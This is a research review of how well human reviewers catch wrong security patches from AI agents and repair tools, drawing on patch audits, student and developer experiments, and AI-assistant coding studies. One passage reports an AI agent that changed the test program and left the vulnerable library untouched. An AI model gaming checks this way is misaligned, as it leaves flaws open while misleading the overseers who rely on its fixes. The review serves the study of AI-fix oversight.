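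Bui and colleagues found two kinds of failure among the 56% of patches that were wrong. About 27% of all the patches left the vulnerability open, and another 29% closed it but broke a feature. They argue that the second kind can still be useful, because a developer can usually repair a broken feature more easily than devise a security fix. The review also changed the ranking of the tools. One that was far ahead on automated tests fell behind others once the reviewers had discounted the bad patches.

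The definition of a correct fix can change the result just as much. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026) built *CodeMechanic*, which adds a check just before a dangerous memory access and shuts the program down if the access would go out of bounds. It does not attempt a full repair. They audited their own tool's patches and those of two competitors by comparing them with the developers' fixes. All the patches had stopped the proof of concept.

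Of the 51 CodeMechanic patches that passed every check, 17 behaved like the developers' fix, 17 blocked the reported access acceptably but did not do everything the developers' fix did, and 17 were incorrect. So a third were wrong by the audit's lenient standard and two thirds by its strict one. Among the competitors, PatchAgent got 13 of 36 wrong by the lenient standard and 31 by the strict one, while San2Patch got 28 of 45 wrong by the lenient standard and 41 by the strict one.

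Zheng and colleagues consider a controlled shutdown acceptable because they mean it as a stopgap until developers write a proper fix. Maintainers may disagree if their server now stops whenever someone sends a malformed file.

*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) used an even lower standard. Four people with at least two years' experience in software security and C or C++ scored patches for 309 vulnerabilities on a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that a patch had the main elements of the official fix but was incomplete, and the researchers counted any score of 3 or higher as workable. That threshold is defensible for a tool that offers drafts to a developer, but using it to measure whether vulnerabilities are gone would count incomplete fixes as successes.

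#### What agreement between reviewers is worth

Having several people read each patch reduces careless mistakes. Bui and colleagues used three readers for every patch and Zhang and colleagues used two. Team Atlanta had a second reader for 456 patches, but more than 500 had passed the automated checks, so only one person judged at least several dozen of them.

At Team Atlanta, only four patches remained in dispute after checking. The reviewers described these as reasonable but imperfect and thought different developers might judge them differently, but the four are included in the 145 patches counted as incorrect. Team Atlanta doesn't publish how often the second reader changed the first one's verdict, which would be better evidence of how hard the judgements were.

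The experts can also agree and both be wrong, and the contest study can't detect this because it treats their verdicts as correct. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 results. If 5 of the other 33 were also wrong in a way neither expert noticed, the experts would have caught 20 of 25 wrong fixes, or 80%, but the published data would look the same. The data also wouldn't reveal a good patch that the experts wrongly rejected, because the study would record it as bad.

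If two people review the patches separately, comparing their lists gives an estimate of how many wrong patches both missed. Suppose one flags 30 patches and the other flags 28, with 24 on both lists. The second reviewer caught 24 of the first reviewer's 30, or 80%. If the second reviewer catches 80% of all wrong patches, there are about 35 in total. The two lists together contain 34, so about one wrong patch got past both. This assumes that neither reviewer raised false alarms and that every flaw is equally easy to spot. Subtle flaws tend to escape everyone, so the real number of misses would probably be higher. None of these groups published the separate lists that the calculation needs.

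#### What the reviewers had that others lack

The contest reviewers worked in favourable conditions. They had the proof of concept and the crash report, and the organisers had planted most of the flaws and so knew their causes. The reviewers also saw many attempts at the same flaw, up to nine per agent in the contest study and ten in Team Atlanta's. A patch that guards a value in the wrong place is easier to spot beside one that guards it in the right place. Team Atlanta used this contrast when it had an AI model choose among several patches.

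The reviewers also had a fairly generous amount of time. They spent about 42 minutes per flaw on MultiRetrieval's 57 results, assuming a 40-hour person-week. They knew that a large part of their job was to find patches that had wrongly passed the tests, so they had a different mindset from someone approving a change that looks finished.

These studies show that specialists can find many errors that every automated check missed. The studies don't measure how many errors they would find when reviewing a single patch with no reference fix and other work waiting.

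None of these studies gave the same patches to developers without a security background, so it is unclear how much the reviewers' security knowledge contributed. Some of the mistakes were visible to anyone who read the diff carefully. Zheng and colleagues show a patch for a video-decoding library in which the agent changed the test program that feeds data to the library and left the vulnerable library unchanged. In another patch, from their own tool, the new check contained a memory address copied from a single run of the program, which would be meaningless the next time the program started.

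Other fixes required knowledge that a general security specialist might also lack. To fix one Wireshark flaw, a person had to understand how the program handles the registers that industrial cameras use to announce themselves on a network.

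## Can reviewers with brief security training tell correct patches from wrong ones?

Reviewers with brief security training could tell correct patches from wrong ones, but not well, in what seems to be the only experiment to test this directly. In *On the acceptance by code reviewers of candidate security patches*, Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) gave master's students machine-made patches that had passed every test and asked them to label each one wrong, partially correct or correct. The students labelled 43.33% of the wrong patches wrong and 10.89% of them correct. They labelled 24.32% of the correct patches correct. Guessing evenly among the three labels would give about 33% on each measure, so the students did better than guessing on the wrong patches and worse on the correct ones.

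### The students and their training

The participants were computer science students at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, not security specialists, and were taking a course taught by the experimenters. Eighty took part, and 72 valid submissions remained after the researchers excluded students who withheld consent or skipped through the training videos. Of these students, 58% had never looked for vulnerabilities and 77% had never done security testing. About a third had found vulnerabilities in university projects, but only about 3% had done so outside their studies.

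The 1.5-hour training introduced common vulnerabilities, then covered injection, information disclosure and denial of service in more detail, and the students practised finding flaws in real code. A week later they learned how repair tools work and installed the software for the experiment. The main lesson was therefore about recognising vulnerabilities, which is a different skill from recognising bad fixes. Only 41% of the students agreed afterwards that the training had been sufficient.

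Every student received the same training. Without an untrained group to compare them with, the experiment can't show whether the 1.5 hours helped.

### The patches

Papotti and colleagues ran a set of repair tools on the 79 Java vulnerabilities that Bui and colleagues had used. The tools produced patches for only 14, and the researchers chose seven of those. One, in JavaMelody, was a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser. The others were a flaw in Spring that exposes files outside the intended folder, an information leak in Cloud Foundry's login server, unsafe handling of incoming data in XStream, and infinite loops in Commons Compress, Commons Imaging and Jenkins.

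The seven tools predate today's language-model agents. Six were general bug-fixing tools, which edit a program until it passes its tests, often by deleting or rearranging code. The seventh, SeqTrans, was built for security and learned its edits from earlier human fixes. Together the tools produced 34 patches. The experts judged 17 wrong, 10 partially correct and 7 correct, and these verdicts served as the ground truth. SeqTrans correctly fixed one of the seven vulnerabilities.

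In a three-hour session, a code editor plug-in highlighted each vulnerable line and listed four or five candidate patches for it. The students rated every patch and then picked one to adopt. They knew where the flaw was and could compare several patches, advantages that a reviewer with a single patch may not have. However, they had to adopt a patch even for the two vulnerabilities where every candidate was wrong.

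### What "partially correct" meant

The researchers called a patch partially correct if it fixed the vulnerability but might break something else. Incomplete fixes would have to count as "wrong", as did patches that drastically changed the program's behaviour, so the experiment gives no separate detection rate for incomplete fixes.

Not all the students used the label "partially correct" as the researchers did. One chose it because a patch checked a session identifier for empty values but still let illegal characters through. If a patch really was incomplete in this way, a student who noticed the flaw and chose "partially correct" would be counted as failing to recognise a wrong patch. In the paper, 23% of verdicts on wrong patches were "partially correct", and an unknown share of these may have been sound judgements made with an ambiguous label.

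### How the verdicts were spread

Papotti and colleagues also published how many students gave each label to each patch. By those counts, the students called 67% of the wrong patches wrong, compared with the published 43.33%, and the paper does not explain the gap. The counts give 22% and 10% for the other two headline figures, close to the published 24.32% and 10.89%.

| True status | Called wrong | Called partially correct | Called correct |
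|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

The students called about two thirds of all the patches wrong, whatever their true status. Random labelling in the same proportions would also have marked 67% of the wrong patches as wrong, so the counts don't show that the students could recognise wrong patches. They did recognise correct ones to some extent, since they labelled 22% of correct patches "correct", compared with 12% of all patches.

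The students approved very few patches, which affects how to read the paper's main conclusion that wrong patches are easier to identify than correct ones. The test behind that conclusion compares the share of wrong patches called wrong with the share of correct patches called correct, so a reviewer who rejected everything would pass it perfectly. Papotti and colleagues infer that code review can filter out bad patches, but for these students that is true only in a limited sense.

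Their second result is better evidence that the students could tell patches apart. The students accepted correct patches about three times as often as partially correct ones. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2022) had predicted no difference in the design and hypotheses they published under the same title before running the experiment.

The patches that each student chose to adopt are also informative. Four of the vulnerabilities had at least one correct patch on offer. There the students chose a correct patch 51% of the time, and random picking would have given 36%. But they chose a wrong patch 31% of the time, almost exactly the rate that random picking would give (30%). Their advantage came entirely from avoiding partially correct patches. For the Commons Imaging flaw, four candidates were partially correct and one was wrong, and 45 of 73 students adopted the wrong one. (The counts come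 to 73 students per patch, one more than the number of valid submissions.)

A possible explanation is that the older tools often break a program by deleting code, which is easy to see in a diff. Students who rated the JavaMelody patches complained that some simply removed the unsafe part. A fix that leaves the attack possible may have no such obvious flaw.

#### A disputed answer key

Three of the seven "correct" patches are doubtful. They fix the endless loop in Commons Compress, judging by the students' comments, by removing code. One student approved because the loop had no purpose, while another thought removing parts of the code was a bad idea. Papotti and colleagues count the first student as right and the second as wrong.

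Yet Bui and colleagues open their paper with this vulnerability, as an example where patches from the same three tools pass every test but are incorrect when compared with the developers' fix. Ranindya Paramitha and Fabio Massacci worked on both papers, and they write that the experiment follows the earlier classification. The tools may have produced different patches on the two occasions, or the researchers may have changed their minds. If the three patches are wrong, the students who rejected them were right, but the overall result would barely change. The students would still have called 22% of the correct patches correct, and they would have mistaken 12% of the wrong ones for correct.

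### What a verdict of "correct" is worth

A reviewer's approval is useful to the extent that correct patches get it more often than wrong ones. These students were 2.2 times as likely to judge a patch correct when it was correct as when it was wrong (a ratio of 24.32 to 10.89).

The share of approved patches that are wrong depends on how many were wrong before review. If 20% of the patches are wrong, the odds that any given patch is correct are 4 to 1. An approval multiplies those odds by 2.2, giving about 9 to 1, so about 10% of the approved patches are wrong. If half the patches are wrong, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 2.2 to 1, and about 31% of the approved patches are wrong.

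The same calculation for 1,000 patches, leaving aside partially correct ones, shows what the review costs:

| | 200 of 1,000 wrong | 500 of 1,000 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches approved | 195 | 122 |
| Wrong patches approved | 22 | 54 |
| Share of approved patches that are wrong | 10% | 31% |
| Correct patches not recognised | 605 of 800 | 378 of 500 |

In both cases the review approves only 11% of the wrong patches, but it also approves only about a quarter of the correct ones. A team that accepted only what these students approved would send back most of its good security fixes, and the vulnerabilities would stay open in the meantime. In hidden tests, a third to two fifths of the patches from the strongest AI agents failed. At those rates, between 18% and 23% of the approved patches would still be wrong.

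A verdict of "wrong" is much less informative. According to the published counts, the students rejected 67% of wrong patches and 56% of correct ones, a ratio of 1.2. If half the patches are wrong, about 55% of the ones they reject will be wrong, barely more than the 50% expected from guessing.

If half the patches were wrong, accepting only those that two such students both approve would cut the share of wrong patches to about 17%. But they would both approve only 6% of the correct patches. These estimates also assume that the students' mistakes are unrelated, which is unlikely, since 15 of the 73 students approved one wrong patch for the Spring flaw and none approved another.

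Papotti and colleagues had earlier piloted the experiment with computer science students, using nearly the same patches but without those from SeqTrans, and got 16 usable sets of answers. Adding up the counts in their appendix shows that the students judged 44% of the correct patches and 22% of the wrong ones to be correct. Both rates are about twice those of the later group, but the ratio between them is similar, at 2.0 compared with 2.2. Sixteen students is a small group, but the results suggest that reviewers' willingness to approve patches can change a great deal from one setting to another while their ability to tell correct patches from wrong ones stays about the same.

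### Telling reviewers that a patch comes from a security tool

After the students had rated the patches and made their choices, the researchers truthfully told one group that SeqTrans was a security tool and falsely told the other group that a general-purpose tool was one. All the students could then revise their choices.

More students adopted the patches from the supposed security tool, both in the group told the truth and in the group given a false label. Many of these switches did not lead to a better patch. Among the students told the truth, 36 switches were from one wrong patch to another and 17 were from a correct patch to a wrong one. The students given the false label switched somewhat more often, but there was too little data to establish whether the true and false labels worked equally well.

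Papotti and colleagues call this authority bias, a term from medicine for the tendency to believe and obey authority figures. They rejected the explanation that the students had used the second look to correct mistakes, because the switches did not lead to better patches.

That argument is weaker for the truthful group. SeqTrans was wrong on six of the seven vulnerabilities, so almost any move towards it led to a wrong patch, whatever the student's reason. For Spring and Jenkins, every available patch was wrong. The students given the false label provide more convincing evidence, because they moved towards a tool that did not merit special trust.

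Some students may also have switched because they took the single new fact and the invitation to think again as a hint from the experimenters, who were their teachers. The experiment had no third group that could revise its choices without any new information. Such a group would have shown how much of the switching came from the label.

Developers may not be aware of this influence. Papotti and colleagues cite a survey in which only 9 of 103 developers mentioned a repair tool's reputation as a reason to trust its patches. No one tested how those developers behaved when they saw a reputable name.

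#### Labels in later experiments

More recent experiments have mostly tested whether reviewers treat code differently when they know AI helped write it. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. For each engineer, they randomly varied whether the accompanying message mentioned AI use and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

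The mention of AI had no detectable effect on the ratings, but engineers rated identical code as lower in quality, less readable and slightly less secure when they believed a junior colleague had written it. Nearly all of them used AI to write code themselves, which may be why the AI label didn't bother them. Butler and colleagues did not check how many engineers had noticed the label, and they measured opinions of the code, not whether the engineers found the bugs planted in it.

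Butler and colleagues cite an earlier study in which an author's seniority did not change students' ratings of code quality. They suggest that professionals react to rank because they work in a hierarchy. Students may care less about job titles, but the Amsterdam students did respond to a claim that a tool specialised in security. Seniority and a security specialism both suggest competence, while "AI used" only describes how someone produced the code. Reviewers may rely on labels that suggest competence when they are unsure about the code, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of label on the same patches.

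Two other studies fit the finding that an AI label matters little to the verdict. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI made no statistically supported difference, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study, reviewers spent up to 60% more time looking at code with an LLM label, though their eyes moved over it in much the same way. Neither study was about security fixes.

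### The order of the patches

Papotti and colleagues cautiously conclude that students may also tend to adopt patches that come earlier in the list. The students adopted the first patch 104 times, the second 143 times and the third 115 times, but the fourth only 66 times and the fifth 78 times. These counts differed significantly from what the researchers would expect if each student took the first patch that looked right.

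The evidence for this is weak. The first patch did worse than the study's model predicted (132 expected) and the second did better (111 expected), which a simple preference for early patches would not produce. The order for each vulnerability also seems to have been the same for all the students, so a popular position may have held a more attractive patch. Shuffling the order for each student would show whether position itself matters.

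### Why the rates do not carry over to specialists

Papotti and colleagues argue that students can stand in for professionals. They cite a study in which the two groups performed similarly when trying an approach for the first time, and repair tools are new to almost everyone. But judging a security patch depends less on familiarity with the tool than on knowing how attacks work and how sound code prevents them, which specialists learn over years. The researchers accept that experience may well matter and that their sample does not represent all developers.

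Specialists might differ from the students in how often they mistake wrong patches for correct ones, how often they recognise correct ones, or both. Recognising more of the correct patches would by itself lower the share of wrong patches among those approved. If half the patches were wrong, and a specialist mistook wrong patches for correct ones as often as the students did (10.89% of the time) but recognised 75% of the correct patches, that share would be 13%, compared with 31% for the students. The 75% is only an illustration, because no one has measured either rate for specialists on these patches.

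The results for correct patches are also limited because they rest on only seven patches, and students accepted some far more often than others. Of the 73 students, 29 accepted one correct patch for the JavaMelody flaw, but only 4 accepted one for Cloud Foundry. A different set of seven could have changed the average considerably, however many students took part.

AI agents also write patches that look more natural than those of the older tools. This might make wrong patches harder to reject, judging by the results for SeqTrans, a tool that learned from human fixes. The students called 14% of its wrong patches correct, against 8% of the wrong patches from the other tools. Even before they knew it was a security tool, they adopted its patches more often than any other tool's, 185 times out of 511, but it was also the only tool with a patch for every vulnerability. If natural-looking patches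 are harder to reject, students reviewing a current model's patches might make more mistakes than the students in Amsterdam did, and specialists might too.

Papotti and colleagues hope to repeat the experiment with better tools and with developers from companies, but no replication seems to have appeared by late 2026. The closest follow-up is an experiment planned by Biolo and colleagues, including Massacci, who also worked on the earlier study. Its participants will repair vulnerable code themselves instead of judging finished patches.

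## Does more security training or experience improve detection?

In experiments on human-written code, developers' years of experience made little measurable difference to how well they found security flaws. No experiment seems to have tested whether training helps reviewers. Developers found many more flaws when asked to look for them, and they did better on widely known kinds of flaw.

Security specialists usually have all four of these advantages, so simply comparing them with other developers would not show which one matters. The four also take very different amounts of time. A manager can ask for a security review in one sentence, and a reviewer can learn about a particular kind of flaw in an afternoon, but a course takes days or weeks and experience takes years.

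In most of this research, developers reviewed new code in which the researchers had planted flaws. The results are therefore indirect evidence about AI fixes, where the reviewer has to decide whether the fix properly removes a known flaw.

### Asking reviewers to look for security problems

Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022), in *Less is More*, asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change that handled sign-ups for a web service. About 71% of the developers had at least three years of professional experience. The change contained two flaws. When the database reported an error, the program wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also hashed stored passwords with MD5, which is too weak to protect them.

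The researchers told the developers to assume that the code compiled and passed its tests, and assigned them at random to four groups. One group got no further instructions. The second learned that the researchers were interested in security issues and read a definition of a vulnerability. The other two groups got the same instructions and a checklist. One checklist had 22 questions adapted from the code review guide of OWASP, an organisation that publishes advice on web security. The other had only seven, all relevant to the code under review.

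| Group | Found the password in the log | Found the use of MD5 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of security (33 developers) | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Asked to look for security issues (41) | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Asked, with the 22-item checklist (35) | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Asked, with the seven-item checklist (41) | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

In the first group, eight developers found one flaw each and nobody found both. Of the 117 developers in the other three groups, 84 found at least one flaw and 43 found both. Braz and colleagues say the instruction made developers eight times more likely to detect a vulnerability, but that figure is an odds ratio. A developer's chance of noticing a given flaw rose about four and a half times, from 12% to 54%.

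The checklists added no significant gain, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest one. For MD5, the seven-item checklist did 7 percentage points better than the instruction alone. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 14 points worse to 28 points better. Some developers said they went back to code they had skimmed because of a checklist item. But a question about the hashing algorithm does little to help someone who doesn't know MD5 is weak, and one developer with a checklist looked at MD5 and judged it a good choice.

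Many reviewers seem to leave security aside until somebody raises it. In the survey reported in *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022), developers raised security mainly after the researchers asked about it. *Influences of developers perspectives on their engagement with security in code* reports an experiment that tried a less direct approach with 124 freelance developers. The researchers primed each developer to think of themselves in terms of one of three identities before reviewing code. The priming did not significantly change the reviews, and attention to security remained intermittent.

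These results don't include false alarms. Every developer in the 2022 experiment reviewed code with the same two flaws, and the researchers counted only whether they found them, so someone who objected to every line would have scored perfectly. The instruction may have made developers better at recognising flaws, or it may partly have made them more likely to object to any code.

A 2013 experiment cited by Braz and colleagues suggests that the second possibility is a real concern. Researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. Developers who reported more of the real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that did not exist.

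### Knowing the particular kind of flaw

A year before the checklist experiment, *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) compared how often developers spotted a famous flaw and an obscure one. The researchers asked 146 developers to review a change to Java code for managing employees' holidays, without telling them the study was about security. Both versions of the change failed to check what the user had entered.

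Eighty developers got a version with an SQL injection flaw. The program pasted an employee's ID into a database command, so an attacker could enter text that changed the command. The other 66 got a version that accepted any whole number as a quantity, including negative numbers, which a user could exploit for improper gain. After the review, the researchers told the developers that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what kind, and let them look again.

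| | SQL injection (80 developers) | Unchecked quantity (66 developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Found it without a warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

Developers were far better at finding the SQL injection, which appears in textbooks, than the unchecked quantity, although the two flaws have the same cause and a similar remedy. The most frequent comment from those who found the SQL injection was that it was common and easy to notice. Familiarity may not explain the whole gap, because spotting the unchecked quantity also required thinking about what the holiday system should allow.

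After the warning, 13 of the 28 developers who had missed the SQL injection found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked quantity found that flaw. Warnings seem to help mainly people who already know what to look for. Eight developers who never found the quantity flaw said they had mistaken an ordinary bug, planted as a control, for the vulnerability. No group looked again without a warning, so some of the 20 extra detections may have come from the second reading alone.

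The developers' comments about their own performance in the 2022 experiment suggest the same thing. Only one developer without the security instruction noticed the password in the log, and that developer worked at a bank that warns its staff about logging sensitive data such as card numbers. Sixteen developers who had the instruction but no checklist missed MD5, and seven of them blamed a lack of knowledge or experience.

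Votipka's University of Maryland dissertation compared how experts and non-experts search for vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experience that guided their searches. Experts' advantage may therefore come largely from the number of flaws they have seen before.

This probably applies to fixes too, as the Log4j2 example from the AI Cyber Challenge suggests. But Votipka studied people searching for vulnerabilities, and nobody has measured how much such memories help people judge fixes.

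### Years of practice

In both of their experiments, Braz and colleagues asked the developers how long they had worked professionally and how long they had used Java. Neither predicted who found the flaws once the researchers controlled for the other factors.

Developers' habits predicted detection somewhat better. In the 2021 study, developers who said they actively considered vulnerabilities when writing code were more likely to find the flaw, as were those who reviewed code more often. In the 2022 study, considering vulnerabilities when coding predicted who found the password in the log, but not who found MD5. Developers who spent longer on the review also found the password more often. The 2022 developers described their habits after the researchers had shown them the two flaws, so those who had found a flaw may have rated themselves more highly.

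These results don't rule out that experience helps. Years of work, security habits and knowledge tend to go together, and their effects are hard to separate with about 150 people. When Braz and colleagues tested the factors one at a time in 2022, several kinds of security practice were associated with finding MD5, but the association disappeared when they analysed all the factors together.

The 2013 experiment also showed that more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate, and none of the 30 developers found all seven vulnerabilities. Similarly, in *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers who use AI assistants, a participant with about 18 months of professional experience caught a critical authorization flaw that more senior participants missed.

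All these experiments mainly recruited ordinary developers. Ten years of building web applications may involve very little security work, so a weak effect of general experience is little evidence about whether experience in finding and exploiting flaws helps. While preparing the 2022 experiment, Braz and colleagues tried out their material on two security engineers, one with five years of professional security experience and the other with two, and both engineers found both flaws.

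Of the 117 developers who had the security instruction in the main experiment, 37% found both flaws, so two of them picked at random would both have done so about one time in seven. The engineers' result is therefore only weak evidence that specialists do better, because with two people it could easily be luck. The researchers also revised the code after the engineers reviewed it, so the developers did not see exactly the same version.

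### Formal training

In the 2021 experiment, developers who had taken a security course or other training were more likely to find the SQL injection. But training made no significant difference when Braz and colleagues analysed all the factors and both flaws together. Even a clear link would be hard to interpret, because people who care about security are more likely to take courses. A proper test would train a random subset of the reviewers, which the Amsterdam experiment did not do.

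According to ITPro's *A quarter of security vulnerabilities are never fully fixed*, SecureFlag, which sells security training to developers, analysed 805,663 attempts to fix flaws on its training platform over two years. About a quarter of them failed.

The failure rate rose to three in ten for two kinds of flaw. One was broken access control, where a program lets people do things they have no permission to do. Some developers disabled the control they were supposed to apply, while others made cosmetic changes that left the vulnerability in place. These exercises also had some of the lowest rates of hint requests, which suggests that many developers did not realise their fix was wrong.

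Emilio Pinna, SecureFlag's chief technology officer, argues in a statement quoted by ITPro that a developer who can't repair a flaw unaided can't dependably check an AI's repair of it either. This is a plausible inference, but SecureFlag measured only whether people could write a fix and did not ask them to judge someone else's. Braz and colleagues warn that writing and reviewing code are different activities, and that findings about one may not carry over to the other.

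The inference could be wrong in either direction. Recognising a bad fix may be easier than writing a good one, since a reviewer can test the code, search for other callers or ask for a second opinion. It may be harder, because an AI model can produce a convincing but bad fix that a struggling developer would not have written.

The failure rate is also hard to apply to real work. It counts attempts, so one person who fails three times and then succeeds may add three failures and one success. The attempts came from training exercises, where people expect to make mistakes and nothing breaks if they do. The published figures don't compare people before and after training, so they can't show whether SecureFlag's courses work.

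The results of such courses might be easier to see if the exercises asked people to judge fixes. Pinna says that training should now aim to produce developers who can tell a correct security fix from one that merely looks plausible. A platform with that many users could test whether a course teaches this skill by showing them a mix of good and bad fixes before and after the course, and comparing their misses and false alarms with those of people who had not yet taken it.

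### What carries over to the review of AI fixes

The instruction to think about security had the largest measured effect, but it may help less with fixes. Someone reviewing a security patch usually knows it is one and often has a report that names the flaw and its location, so they already have most of what Braz and colleagues gave their second group. The Amsterdam students knew where each flaw was and still struggled to tell correct patches from wrong ones, so their problem was probably not a lack of attention to security.

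A vulnerability report may even narrow a reviewer's attention. A reviewer who knows that a patch should stop a buffer overflow will check the length of the copy, but may not think about a new use-after-free in the error handling. For that second flaw, the reviewer may be in about the same position as the developers who got no security instruction. Asking reviewers specifically whether the patch adds a flaw might help, but nobody seems to have tested this.

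The other gap is that no study since 2025 seems to have compared security specialists with other developers on the same AI-written fixes. The closest is *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), which examines separately how programming experience and security experience affect the security of software that people develop with AI tools such as Google's Gemini. However, it concerns the code people produce, not their ability to judge a finished fix. The experiment planned by Biolo and colleagues will not fill the gap either, because they want to recruit general developers.

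Without such a comparison, nobody can say how often specialists miss bad AI fixes or reject good ones. A company also cannot know whether a specialist or the developer who maintains the program would accept fewer bad fixes.

A useful experiment would ask specialists and ordinary developers what they knew about each kind of flaw, then give both groups the same correct and incorrect fixes, instructions and amount of time. If developers caught 45% of the bad fixes and specialists 65%, the researchers would need about 90 judgments of bad fixes from each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and more judgments if each person made several. Team Atlanta's evaluation, one of the largest reviews of AI fixes by specialists, had eight people.

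## Do security-aware programmers notice insecure AI suggestions?

In one experiment, programmers with some security background copied fewer AI suggestions than others did, but nobody has shown that the suggestions they rejected were the insecure ones. In the largest recent experiment, security experience did not significantly affect how secure the finished code was.

In these experiments, people wrote new code with an AI assistant, and researchers then checked it for flaws. None of the researchers set out to recruit security specialists, so "security background" usually means a class or some work on security features. The older experiments used models that wrote far worse code than current ones, so their failure rates are mostly out of date. How people decide whether to trust a suggestion has probably changed less.

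### Five short security tasks

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2023), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues asked 47 people to write five short functions that are easy to write insecurely. The tasks were to encrypt and decrypt a message, sign a message, open files only from a permitted folder, add a record to a database, and format a number as text in C. Thirty-three people had an assistant that ran codex-davinci-002, an early OpenAI code model, and 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and knew that the problems concerned security.

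Most participants were students, 15% were professionals, and 14 of the 47 had taken a computer security class. The researchers graded every answer by hand and recorded how often participants copied the assistant's output into their own code.

| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it | Outputs copied by people without security experience | Outputs copied by people with it |
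|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption (Python) | 21% | 43% | 22.4% | 9.2% |
| Signing (Python) | 3% | 21% | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| Database record (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% | 25.3% | 6.7% |
| Number formatting (C) | 21% | 14% | 0% | 0% |

People with the assistant did worse on every task except the one in C, where many of the "secure" answers did not work or solved an easier problem. The unassisted group had only 14 people, so 21% of that group is three people.

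One of the headline differences in Perry and colleagues' study is doubtful because their text and results table disagree. They write that 36% of the assisted participants produced database code open to SQL injection, compared with 7% of the others, and call the difference significant. The table puts the second figure at 21%, which would be three people instead of one. The table also matches the share of working answers they report. If three is right, a gap of this size could easily be chance.

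In the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a path began with `/safedir`, without first working out where the path led. A path such as `/safedir/../secret.txt` passes that check but points outside the folder. The faulty fix in plexus-utils also relied on comparing the beginnings of paths. One participant, who had been programming for 12 years but had never taken a security class, asked the assistant to refuse files outside the folder, received a check of this kind and submitted it.

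#### What a security class was worth

Perry and colleagues found that, across all five tasks, people who had not taken a security class had about half the odds of writing a secure answer, after controlling for access to the AI assistant, student status and years of programming. The estimated effect of having the assistant was about as large. The evidence is thin because the pooled result only just reached the usual significance threshold (p = 0.049), and no difference on any individual task remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

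The analysis also covers people who had no assistant. It suggests that those who had taken a class wrote safer code, but the researchers didn't test whether a class helped people resist bad suggestions.

The copying rates are closer to that question. People with security experience copied much less on the encryption and database tasks, but about as much as everyone else on the signing and folder tasks. However, someone can copy less without choosing better. Suppose an assistant makes 100 suggestions for the database task and 60 of them allow SQL injection. Someone who copies 25 at random takes in about 15 bad ones, while someone who copies 7 at random takes in about 4, so about 60% of what each person copied is bad. Showing that security knowledge helps people pick out the bad suggestions would have required separate copying rates for secure and insecure ones.

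Security background seems to have helped very little on the signing task. The assistant tended to suggest a library with an unsafe source of randomness, which can expose the secret key. Only one of the 33 participants who had the assistant wrote a secure answer, so at least nine of the ten who had taken a security class did not.

In another case, an assistant offered encryption code to a participant who had 48 years of programming experience and had taken a security class. The code used a sound method but left out the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient detect tampering. The participant assumed the tag was unnecessary because the assistant hadn't included it, and submitted the code. The code had no incorrect line to notice because the flaw was an omission, and such omissions are also common in incomplete fixes.

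#### Trust and effort

On every task, people with the assistant rated their answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Among people with the assistant, those who wrote insecure answers trusted it more than those who wrote secure ones. On the folder task, the average trust rating was 4.0 for people with insecure answers and 1.5 for people with secure answers. The gap was similar on the signing task, 3.53 against 1.0, but the 1.0 appears to be one person's rating.

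People gave these trust ratings after finishing, so the ratings can't show that trust caused the mistakes. Someone who had spent an hour correcting the assistant would naturally trust it less by the end.

Participants who put more effort into working with the assistant tended to write more secure code. Most of the secure answers (87%) differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced. Prompts that supplied a function's outline or some helper code led to secure answers more often than prompts that fed the assistant's last output back to it. On the encryption task, 20% of the people who adjusted the assistant's temperature, a setting that controls how varied its outputs are, wrote insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who left it alone. Perry and colleagues acknowledge that people who explore a tool's settings may just be better programmers.

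The published percentages imply that only two participants asked the assistant about security, although the researchers had told all of them that the problems were security-related.

### A shopping list in C

An experiment at New York University had a more reassuring result. For *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) recruited 58 students and gave them two weeks to write a shopping list program in C. The program stored its items in a linked list, in which each item holds a pointer to the next. The students had to complete 11 functions that added, removed, swapped, saved and loaded items. Half the students, chosen at random, received suggestions as they typed from code-cushman-001, a smaller OpenAI model.

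Some of the students came from a course in application security, but the researchers did not measure anyone's security knowledge or compare those students with the rest. About half said they had written a linked list in C before.

Three of the researchers read the code together, without knowing which group each student belonged to. The audit took 66 person-hours. They recorded every memory error and similar weakness, and counted a weakness as severe if its kind was on a published list of the 25 most dangerous.

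The assisted students averaged up to 22% fewer severe bugs per line. Sandoval and colleagues did not claim that the assistant made code safer, because they tested only whether it made code much worse. In a non-inferiority test like theirs, researchers choose in advance how much harm they would tolerate, here 10% more bugs, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. The data ruled out a larger increase for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but narrowly failed to for functions that also passed the basic tests (p = 0.06).

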